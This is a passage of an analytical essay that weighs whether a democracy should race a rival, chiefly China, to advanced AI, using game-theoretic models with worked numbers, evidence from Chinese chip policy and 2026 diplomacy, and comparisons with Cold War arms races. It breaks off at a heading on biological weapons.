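In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses takes full precautions, while a state that races gains speed but has a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. This risk is the same for both states. The 15% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, based on surveys of AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

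The four quantities determine which of four "worlds" the two states are in. In *Preemption*, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than it fears a catastrophe. In *Trust*, there are two stable outcomes, one where both race and one where both pause, as in the trust dilemma. In *Safe Harmony*, both pause, because racing is too dangerous to be worth it. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

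Roussel and colleagues illustrate two levels of uncertainty, the lower of which is 0.1. At that level, if two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, the formulas place them in Preemption when losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, in Trust from there up to about 8.9 times, and in Safe Harmony above that. So a government that thinks losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good already has a reason to pause if its rival will.

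Changing the other quantities moves these borders. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, Trust begins at a cost of about 0.8 and Safe Harmony at about 2.2. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, Trust again begins at about 0.8, because a state with less to fear from losing has less reason to race. A government that convinces its rival that whoever wins AI wins everything therefore gives that rival more reason to race, and raises the cost at which Trust begins.

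The effect of the capability gap is the most relevant to the case for a democratic lead. A larger gap makes the leader more willing to pause, as Anthropic hopes, but makes the laggard less willing. Suppose the harm from lost control is set at 3. Two equal states are then in Trust, where they could both pause. If one state instead leads by 0.2, its chance of winning an even contest rises to 88%, and it will pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard will race, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The wider lead therefore rules out both an all-out race and a mutual pause. The result is still safer than a race between equals, with about a 6% chance of catastrophe instead of 15%, but the leading democracy now has a more than one in three chance of losing to its rival.

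Roussel and colleagues argue that the states may be moving out of Preemption because the perceived cost of lost control is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. But the polls are American, and most of the government action dates from 2023 and 2024. President Trump's remarks of September 2026 suggest that the White House doesn't see that cost as high. The model also assumes that both states see the danger the same way, and one worried government can't bring about Trust alone.

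When both states pause in Roussel and colleagues' model, one of them still wins, only more slowly and without risk. If the winner takes everything, the other still ends up subordinate. The model has no outcome in which neither state dominates. A laggard with a 12% chance might well refuse such a pause but accept an agreement under which neither side builds superintelligence. By leaving this option out, the model probably makes restraint look harder than it is, at least for the weaker side.

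### What the rival does if the democracy holds back

In the one-off games above, each side chooses without seeing what the other has chosen, so the rival's chance of racing is the same whichever option the democracy takes. Real governments watch each other, so we need two probabilities. Let **r1** be the chance that the rival seeks dominance if the democracy seeks the lead, and **r0** the chance that it does if the democracy holds back. In its strongest form, the premise that the rival will press on regardless means that r0 is 1. Rendall and colleagues, who think China isn't yet determined to race but may feel compelled to if talk of a race takes hold, in effect believe that r1 is higher than r0.

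An example shows how the two numbers matter. All its figures are invented. Dominance by the rival is a loss of 100, and so is losing control of AI. Dominance by the democracy is a loss of 20, since even a friendly power that nobody can resist is dangerous. A world in which no one dominates has its own dangers and counts as a loss of 10. A side that races alone comes to dominate. If both race, humans lose control 15% of the time, and the democracy wins 80% of the remaining races. The expected loss from a race is then

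0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100) = 45.6.

The democracy's losses, where lower is now better, are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **Democracy holds back** | 10 | 100 |
| **Democracy seeks the lead** | 20 | 45.6 |

For the democracy this is a trust dilemma, since it does better to hold back if the rival does and to seek the lead if the rival seeks dominance. Suppose the rival seeks dominance with probability r1 = 0.9 if the democracy seeks the lead, and with probability r0 if the democracy holds back. The democracy's expected loss from seeking the lead is then 0.9 × 45.6 + 0.1 × 20, or about 43.0. Its expected loss from holding back is 100 × r0 + 10 × (1 − r0), which is 10 + 90 × r0. The two are equal when r0 is about 0.37, so the democracy should seek the lead if r0 is higher than that and hold back if it is lower.

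The break-even point moves a good deal when we change one assumption and keep the rest.

| Change to the example | Break-even r0 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
| A world without dominance costs 40, not 10 | 0.05 |
| r1 is 0.5, not 0.9 | 0.25 |
| A race never ends in lost control | 0.27 |
| 40% of races end in lost control | 0.53 |
| The democracy wins only half of the controlled races | 0.57 |
| A winner comes to dominate only half the time | 0.50 |

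The choice is most sensitive to how bad we think a world in which no one dominates would be. Someone who thinks a lasting rivalry between states with powerful AI would be very dangerous, and gives it a loss of 40, should favour seeking the lead even if the chance that the rival would exploit restraint is only 6%. Such a person hardly needs the inevitability premise. Much of the dispute that seems to be about China may instead be about whether a balance of power could last.

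If the loss is 40, the democracy's table becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because seeking the lead is now better in both columns. Yet holding back is still the better policy if r0 is below 0.05. The rule that a state should pick whatever is better in every column holds only if its choice doesn't affect which column it ends up in, and here seeking the lead makes it very likely that the rival will race. So if the rival responds strongly enough to the democracy's choice, even proof that AI is a prisoner's dilemma wouldn't show that the democracy should seek the lead.

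The case for leading can survive proof that it makes the rival more likely to race, though critics often argue as if it can't. In the first version of the example, suppose that seeking the lead raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected loss from holding back is now 55, while the expected loss from seeking the lead is still 43. Seeking the lead remains the better policy because a 50% chance of facing the rival's bid unprepared is worse than a much likelier race. The argument for leading requires r0 to be high, but it doesn't require r0 to equal r1.

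Advocates make the opposite mistake when they point out that China is racing now, while the United States is openly trying to win. That is evidence about r1. It bears on r0 only to the extent that they can show the Chinese effort has causes American restraint wouldn't remove, which requires evidence from Chinese decisions or from what rivals did in earlier arms races. Advocates who set r0 at 1 without such evidence have assumed what they need to show. In the example, holding back then carries a loss of 100, and seeking the lead comes out 57 points better.

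## What China's conduct shows

Estimating r0, the chance that the rival seeks dominance if the democracy holds back, requires judging from China's actions whether its government is seeking dominance through advanced AI and how far those actions respond to the United States. China could want dominance for reasons unrelated to American policy, or build an enormous AI industry because of American pressure without wanting to dominate anyone.

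### What came before what

Dates can't prove that one event caused another, but they can rule some causes out.

| Date | Event | American moves around it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | China sets up a national fund for its chip industry | Eight years before the export controls |
| May 2015 | Made in China 2025, an industrial plan, calls for more domestic production of chips and other advanced goods | Three months after Washington restricted sales to four Chinese supercomputing institutions |
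| March 2016 | AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | Seven months before the White House published an AI research plan |
| July 2017 | China's national AI plan aims at world leadership by 2030 | Nine months after the White House plan, and nearly two years before Washington blacklisted Huawei |
| October 2022 | Export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools begin | Washington tightened them in 2023 and 2024 |
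| May 2024 | China announces the third round of its chip fund | Nineteen months after the controls began |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its R1 reasoning model | Three months before Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| August 2025 | China publishes detailed goals for AI+, its programme to spread AI through the economy | A month after the American AI Action Plan, though China's premier had announced AI+ in March 2024 |
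| September 2025 | Alibaba's chief executive presents a roadmap to superintelligence | Two months after the Action Plan |
| March 2026 | China adopts its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 | Three months after President Trump agreed to sales of the H200 chip |
| November 2026 | China's commerce ministry threatens countermeasures | The same week as new American limits on chips and rented computing power |

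The early rows rule out the simplest version of the critics' claim that the export controls made China want its own AI and chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* dates the release of Huawei's Ascend AI chip to 2018, four years before the controls.

But a policy can predate the controls and still be a response to the United States. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much American intelligence agencies spied through American technology. That gave Chinese officials a reason to want their own hardware a year before the chip fund. The table includes no date when China had nothing to fear from the United States, so we can't use it to see how China would act without that fear.

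No government was making a bid for superiority when AlphaGo, a program built by a British company owned by Google, beat a South Korean Go player. Yet the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment, and China's national plan followed 16 months after the match. If he is right, a technical success can alarm a rival government even when nobody meant it as a challenge. Something similar may have happened in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model, which can find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared the model to a "fully automatic Gatling gun", mounted while China was still sharpening its swords.

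A democracy that held back would still build AI, so its companies would keep producing surprises like these. American restraint would reduce the pressure on the Chinese government but not remove it.

The later rows are harder to interpret. Actions after October 2022 could be responses to the export controls, but China's government had been making industrial plans for decades and would have made more anyway.

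### Chips, money and stated aims

The United States is far ahead in computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, and probably between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. The world total is about 20 million, so China has roughly a seventh, and all other countries together have about six times as much as China. 80,000 Hours gives a much larger gap, with the United States alone having 16 times as much as China, perhaps because ChinaTalk includes computing power that Chinese companies use through data centres abroad.

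Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access to foreign data centres supplied 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled share at roughly a third through 2025, but seems to leave rented computing out of the total. Leaving it out of the think tank's total too raises the smuggled share from 22% to 29%, so the two estimates roughly agree.

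China depends heavily on American chips, many of them in Malaysia and other countries where Washington has influence. A government that planned to dominate the United States through AI would hardly choose this dependence, but the Chinese government may have had no choice, since Chinese factories can't make enough chips.

Spending is harder to compare, because much Chinese public money passes through local governments and state banks. The chip fund's third round came to $47.5 billion, to be spent over many years. In February 2025 Alibaba promised about $53 billion over three years for AI and cloud computing. Nvidia, whose main customers are American technology companies, expects revenue of $130 billion in a single quarter, excluding any data-centre sales to China, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. That quarter's revenue would exceed the total for both Chinese programmes.

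The two governments also describe different goals. The American AI Action Plan opens with a race for global dominance. China's AI+ programme is mostly about use, and aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In its October 2025 recommendations for the current five-year plan, the Chinese Communist Party asked for AI throughout industry and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. The second request is much more urgent, and it concerns dependence on foreign suppliers.

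In April 2026 Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told a congressional committee that China was running "several different AI races". He said that some Chinese companies talk about AGI, but that policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about making models efficient, getting people to use them, and putting AI into machines such as robots.

Chan gives two kinds of reason for this: the government's priorities, and a shortage of chips and capital. Which counts for more will affect what China does once the shortage ends. If Chinese leaders prefer useful AI to superintelligence, they may go on preferring it when chips become plentiful. But if they talk about factories only because they lack the chips and capital for anything more ambitious, they will raise their aims when they have them.

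### Two readings of the same plans

Paul Triolo, writing in The Cairo Review in 2025, thinks Americans have misread what Chinese AI is for. He says the companies building the most advanced Chinese models are civilian, have few or no links to the army, and focus on civilian uses. He thinks officials in Beijing know about the American idea of a decisive strategic advantage but probably haven't thought through what it implies.

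Triolo's point about companies is less reassuring than it sounds, because an army can buy a model from a firm with no special ties to it. Anthropic reports that the People's Liberation Army has bought DeepSeek's. Triolo doesn't think China is harmless either, and he warns that the idea of an arms race to AGI now appears to be self-fulfilling.

In April 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published a debate, "Is China racing to AGI?", in which one side argued that it was not. Rendall and colleagues cite the debate to support their view that China isn't obviously racing. They also point to a contrary NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were beginning to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed.

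A few days before that report, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in Hangzhou that AGI was certain to come and would be only a beginning, and that the goal was superintelligence that could improve itself. He described three stages, in which AI learns from people, then assists them and finally surpasses them. His speech made it harder to claim that only Americans talked about AI this way.

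Wu runs a company that sells computing power, and he was addressing its customers. If we discount Sam Altman's warnings about China because he was asking for money, we should discount Wu's roadmap for the same reason. Wu was also speaking for his company rather than the government, whose AI+ goals, published a month earlier, were much more practical.

A Chinese company could build superintelligence even if the government never decided to seek it. The Communist Party, which has more power over Chinese companies than Washington has over American ones, could then take control of the system. Government plans that don't mention superintelligence are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that China won't build it.

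Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from the same plans. It treats AI+ as a way for China to make up for weaker models. It also observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be withholding their best models more often, after years of releasing them openly. That could be an early sign of a contest between states, though investors who want revenue would also advise a company to withhold its best models.

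The disagreement is partly about what counts as a race. Triolo and Chan mostly deny that China is racing towards superintelligence, while Anthropic mostly claims that China wants to be the leading AI power. Both can be right, but neither claim settles whether China wants dominance, which is what the inevitability premise is about.

People who believe that AI will decide everything may also mistake China's older aims for aims about AI. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, who keeps meeting people in San Francisco who are convinced that Beijing wants Taiwan for its chip factories. He points out that Beijing had wanted Taiwan for about seven decades before anyone was talking about AI.

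### The export controls as a test

The export controls are the clearest test of how China responds to the United States, because Washington made a large change on a known date.

Chinese companies did change their behaviour. Before American sanctions, Huawei bought about $2.5 billion worth of chips a year from Intel and was a major customer of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, according to HK01's *《紐時》專訪華為任正非*. After Washington began to restrict it in 2019, Huawei turned to Chinese suppliers, and it now spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development. In an interview that the New York Times published in November 2026, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, credited Trump and asked the paper to pass on his thanks. He also said that China would overtake the United States in chips (Stan, 2026, *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump*).

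Ren has an obvious reason to make the sanctions sound futile. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, says the people in China who call the existing ones futile are mostly officials and state media, while executives at Chinese AI companies complain that they can't get enough chips.

The government had been paying for a domestic chip industry since 2014, but Chinese AI companies preferred to buy from Nvidia, and they still did two years after the controls began. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered around a million chips to China. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow self-sufficiency. Companies that can't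 buy from Nvidia have to consider Huawei's chips. So the controls probably increased the companies' willingness to support a domestic chip industry more than they increased the government's ambition to build one.

The effort has not yet produced many chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, close to the figure Anthropic cites. For now, Huawei's main difficulty is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In a piece for the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for all American production.

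These numbers are good evidence against the claim that the controls have already backfired, but they are a poor measure of whether the controls made China try harder. Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's falls whenever Nvidia grows faster, even if Huawei doubles its production. The controls also cover the machines and memory that China needs to make chips, so they could strengthen its wish to make its own chips while reducing its ability to do so.

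The latest restrictions are tougher: since 19 November 2026, Washington has required overseas data centres to get a licence before they provide Chinese companies with computing power above a set threshold, and it has extended licensing for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia and several other countries. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal to lease data-centre capacity in Indonesia, and that the new rules could delay the next model from Zhipu, which makes GLM, until 2027. It also quotes David Shin, a South Korean defence researcher, who expects the restrictions to hurt China in the short term but speed up its own chipmaking. Both effects are likely, but after a few weeks only the short-term harm is visible.

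This evidence supports both the advocates' conclusion that American policy can slow China down and the critics' conclusion that the policy has given Chinese companies a reason to stop relying on American suppliers. It doesn't show whether the Chinese government wants dominance, because an ambitious government and a frightened one would both want a secure supply of chips.

### When Washington offered better chips

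If shortage alone explained China's apparent lack of interest in a race, the government should have welcomed the H200. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 was far better for training AI than any chip then available in China. DeepSeek's researchers found that the best Chinese alternative, Huawei's Ascend 910C, performed 60% as well as the older H100.

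Trump agreed to H200 sales to China in December 2025, and in January his administration began considering licences case by case. By May it had approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but Forkast reports that the deals stalled because Chinese regulators hadn't cleared them. In July the Chinese government was preparing to allow limited purchases. According to analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), the government wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips and remained committed to self-sufficiency.

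The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could buy up to about 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Sales then picked up briefly, and in the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the family that includes the H200, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*, a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. That is less than 2% of the revenue Nvidia expects in the following quarter. Nvidia then stopped the shipments without explanation. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

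The Chinese government held up deals for Nvidia's H200 chips for months so that its own chip industry would have customers. A government that believed superintelligence was two years away and would be decisive should have taken every H200 it could get. The delay is some of the best evidence that China isn't racing to build superintelligence, because the government gave up something valuable and didn't just describe its aims.

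But delay may have harmed China less than it seems. Chinese companies could already rent American chips in Southeast Asia or buy smuggled ones, so the government could keep H200s out of the mainland and its laboratories would still have some American chips. It may also have feared, with reason, that Washington would change its policy again. Washington stopped sales of the weaker H20 in April 2025, allowed the stronger H200 eight months later, and brought in its new restrictions in November 2026. An ambitious government that wanted to win in 2035 might refuse to rely on such a supplier, just as a frightened one would.

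The H200 episode is therefore stronger evidence against a short race than against a long one. It also doesn't show how China would respond to American restraint, because the United States was still openly trying to win.

### The talks of 2026

In September 2026 Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI, which the American side calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the two sides would meet for it by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi also agreed on a channel through which each government could warn the other of serious AI incidents. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and hoped the dialogue would prevent misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed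 on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

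China has made agreements about AI while competing in it. In 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement extends this principle to other major military operations. China's repeated acceptance of some limits is evidence against the view that its government will refuse them all.

China gives up little by accepting these limits, however. The Communist Party has spent decades making sure it controls the army, so it has its own reasons not to hand the army to a machine. Nothing announced in Shenzhen restricts how fast either country develops AI, how much computing power it uses or whether it builds superintelligence. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

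China's response to the new chip restrictions, which Washington announced three days before the meeting, is more revealing. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi welcomed Trump at the airport with a hug. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia García Herrero, who thinks China needs to stop the spiral of new controls and should hold off on restricting rare earths, the metals that many Western manufacturers buy from it. At least for a few days, China responded to pressure with diplomacy and did not announce that it would speed up.

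A few days of patience are weak evidence of what the Chinese government plans to do later. It had good reason to be patient whatever its plans, because it had a trade truce to protect, another summit due in Miami in December, and AI companies that still needed American chips.

### What this supports about r0

China would almost certainly keep developing AI if the United States held back. It has reasons for the chip fund, the national plan and AI+ that American restraint wouldn't remove, including economic growth and the party's wish to control its own population. If r0 were the chance that China keeps building AI, it would be close to 1.

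But r0 is the chance that China seeks *dominance*, and the evidence for that is much thinner. It is mainly an army that hopes to surpass the American one, a company's roadmap to superintelligence, and a government whose methods at home make people fear what it would do abroad. The evidence against it is plans that focus on using AI, months of delay over the best chips on offer, and agreements to keep humans in charge of weapons. An advocate who sets r0 at 1 claims far more than Chinese conduct supports. A critic who sets it near 0 has to assume that the army's ambitions would fade if American pressure did, which nobody has shown.

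It's also unclear how far r0 is below r1. The controls changed what Chinese companies bought, and probably how hard they worked with Huawei. We have no documented case of a Chinese decision to seek dominance, whether or not it followed from an American decision. The critics predict that American pressure will cause a reaction, and there has been one, but so far it looks more like an effort to do without American suppliers than a bid for dominance.

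More documents would help only a little, because the United States has not held back since the controls began. To observe r0 directly, we would need years of American restraint that Chinese leaders believed in. Even then, a government that lacked the chips to make a bid would behave much like one that didn't want to.

The answer may change as well. Chinese officials who had little interest in superintelligence in 2025 have since watched American models find software flaws on a scale that no human team could match. Some may now want such systems for defence, and a few may want more. In the worked example with invented losses, the break-even r0 was about 0.37. From the same events, someone could reasonably put r0 below that value if they think the Chinese government's priorities explain its conduct, or above it if they think a shortage of chips does.

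## What earlier arms races show

The Chinese leadership's deliberations on AI are secret, but some earlier rivals' secrets have at least partly come out, so we can compare what people said a rival would do with what it did. In three past races, Americans built a weapon, or more of one, partly because they thought a rival would. In a fourth, they gave up a weapon, but the rival carried on with it.

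### The German atomic bomb

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and physicists in several countries soon realised that a bomb might be possible. Germany had some of the world's best nuclear physicists, and it had gained uranium mines when it took the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia that October. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who moved to Liverpool in 1939, at first tried not to think about the possibility. He later explained, according to The Independent, that he feared "someone would put the idea into practice", though it didn't occur to him that he would do so himself.

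Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the atomic bomb, at its Los Alamos laboratory in early 1944, for a reason that many scientists shared. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, quotes his argument that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. Rotblat never wanted anyone to use it, even against the Germans.

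By then Germany had dropped out of the race. The German army had supported uranium research from 1939, but in 1942 it concluded that a bomb couldn't arrive in time to affect the war. The scientists went on with modest reactor experiments and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission following the Allied armies found some of the German scientists' papers in Strasbourg, which showed how little they had done.

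The prediction was wrong, but it was reasonable in 1939 and even in 1942. Nobody in London or Washington could tell how far the German programme had got, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. We now know that Germany wouldn't have had a bomb even if the United States had held back in 1942, but a government that counted on this at the time would have been gambling. The argument from misplaced trust is strongest in a case like this, where the enemy is already at war and bent on conquest.

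The argument that Germany might build an atomic bomb first lost its force towards the end of 1944. In remarks quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat said he had already begun to doubt that his presence at Los Alamos was justified, but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. When he learned that they had given up long before, he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and hardly anyone went with him.

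*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay Rotblat published in 1985, gives his colleagues' reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. He thought most had no moral qualms and were content to let other people decide what to do with their work. He recalled that in March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing four decades later and admitted that he might not have Groves's exact words.

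Fear of a German bomb explains why the Manhattan Project began but not why it continued. The project had acquired other purposes, so it could go on after its scientists' original reason for joining disappeared.

We can be less sure what would have happened if the Americans had stopped at that point. The Soviet Union had spies at Los Alamos and had begun its own small programme in 1943, so it would probably have built a bomb eventually. But Stalin made this an urgent priority only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima with a bomb it had built because it feared Germany. The first Soviet device, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of an American one.

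### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test came sooner than most American officials had expected. Some of them, along with the physicist Edward Teller, called for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, or "super", which uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion in a form of hydrogen. They argued that the Soviet Union would surely try to build one too.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority effort. They thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They explained that once the design worked, the fuel was so cheap that only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit its size. A bomb that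 an aircraft could carry might be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones and devastate hundreds of square miles.

The committee wanted the United States to hold back on one weapon but stay in the nuclear competition and remain strong in others. It urged the commission to study new plants for making bomb material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield. It strongly favoured "boosters", which use a little fusion fuel to strengthen an ordinary atomic bomb.

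The members disagreed about how firm the commitment should be, and set out their views in two annexes. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional promise never to build the super. They answered the argument that the Russians might build one anyway by saying that American work on the weapon wouldn't deter them, and that if the Soviet Union used a super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a super of its own. They also thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have the weapon within ten years.

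The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the super "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted American restraint to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed that the President invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that even without inspectors, the United States would very probably detect another power's test and could retaliate with its atomic bombs.

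Neither the majority nor Fermi and Rabi had to assume that Stalin would refrain from building a hydrogen bomb. The majority's argument works even if he was certain to build one, so long as atomic bombs were enough to deter him. Fermi and Rabi also proposed a way to find out whether he would refrain.

President Truman decided on 31 January 1950 to go ahead with developing the hydrogen bomb. According to a widely repeated account of the meeting, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. This reasoning is incomplete, because a rival that can build a weapon may not do so, and a country may be able to live with a rival's weapon without building the same one.

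The Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who later became a dissident, joined a group studying the weapon in 1948 and came up with a usable design that year. The Soviet government also reacted to the Americans, issuing a decree that strengthened the program less than a month after Truman's announcement. The United States tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a true one in November 1955, so the majority had been too optimistic about the timing.

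Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his circle from building the weapon, and that they would have seen American restraint as a trick or as foolishness to exploit. Sakharov was a scientist, not one of Stalin's advisers, so he was partly guessing about what went on in the Kremlin. But he knew the programme from inside and had no wish to flatter American hawks, and the dates support him. If r0 is the chance that the rival builds the weapon, it was probably close to 1 in this case.

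Even so, it isn't clear that the United States needed to hurry. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in his 1976 book *The Advisors* that it could have waited without losing much. Suppose it had followed the committee's advice and begun serious work only after the Soviet test of August 1953. York estimated that even if Soviet scientists had then moved as fast as they did, the Americans would have had a true hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviets or soon after. He thought Soviet progress would more likely have been slower without the American test to spur it. In the meantime the United States had a large lead in atomic bombs, and in November 1952 it tested one with a yield of 500 kilotons, more than 30 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

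York's argument is persuasive about the military balance but less so about politics. If Americans had learned in 1953 that only the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb of any kind, they might have panicked, and Soviet leaders might have tried to use their advantage in a crisis. These risks are real, but they fall far short of Soviet dominance. American restraint probably wouldn't have prevented the Soviet bomb, but it might have delayed it, and it would have given Stalin's successors a proposal to consider after he died in 1953.

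### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than they did. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief, claiming in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of the missiles.

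American intelligence agencies estimated Soviet missile numbers mostly from test flights and guesses about factory capacity. One estimate, reproduced in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, was that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ICBMs ready to launch by mid-1961. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, compares the figures that different agencies gave in 1960. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a Soviet missile threat, gave the highest figure. The Army and Navy gave much lower ones, and the CIA's was in between.

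The first spy satellite to return pictures flew in August 1960 and took usable photographs of more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. By September 1961 the agencies had enough photographs to sharply reduce their estimate of how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had deployed. The new estimate appears in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the Soviet Union had actually deployed four, at its one operational base.

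| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Earlier joint estimate | 140–200 |
| Air Force, 1960 | About 200 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | About 50 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Missiles deployed at the operational base | 4 |

In September 1961 the Air Force still rejected the lower figure, partly because it took the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" as a sign of a substantial missile force. Khrushchev was threatening the West over Berlin at the time, but a government may make threats because it is weak. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported in 1961 that senior Soviet generals considered the missile a failure and Khrushchev's boasts a bluff.

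The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in deployed ICBMs by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, according to Bird and Bird. By then it had already responded to the Soviet lead it thought it saw, starting or speeding up about a dozen programmes for striking the Soviet Union after Sputnik. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960, and his administration expanded the American missile force even as the evidence for the gap collapsed. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

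The intelligence agencies were only partly to blame. In notes that appear in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), an official wrote that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but hadn't caused it, attributing it instead to the impression that Soviet tests and space flights had made on everyone. The CIA had an interest in saying so, but the politicians and generals who wanted a larger force would probably have cited Sputnik whatever the estimates were.

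The prediction looked more accurate a few years later. The agencies expected 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. A later estimate published by the State Department put the number at 205 to 235 for mid-1964 and 250 to 350 for mid-1965. Around 1970 the Soviet Union overtook the United States in land-based ICBMs, but it didn't come to dominate, because American submarines and bombers could still have destroyed it.

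American restraint in 1961 would probably have made the Soviet build-up smaller or later but not prevented it. Soviet engineers were probably already designing a better missile in 1958, before the United States had deployed any ICBMs, and the American agencies believed that Soviet leaders had long wanted several hundred launchers. These facts suggest that the Soviet Union would have built a sizeable force anyway. But the agencies also expected Soviet goals to depend on how many protected missile sites the United States built, and in 1962 Soviet leaders saw from the Cuban missile crisis how far behind they were. Waiting for the photographs would have put the United States in little extra danger, since the Soviet Union couldn't have launched more than a couple of dozen missiles at it.

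### Biological weapons

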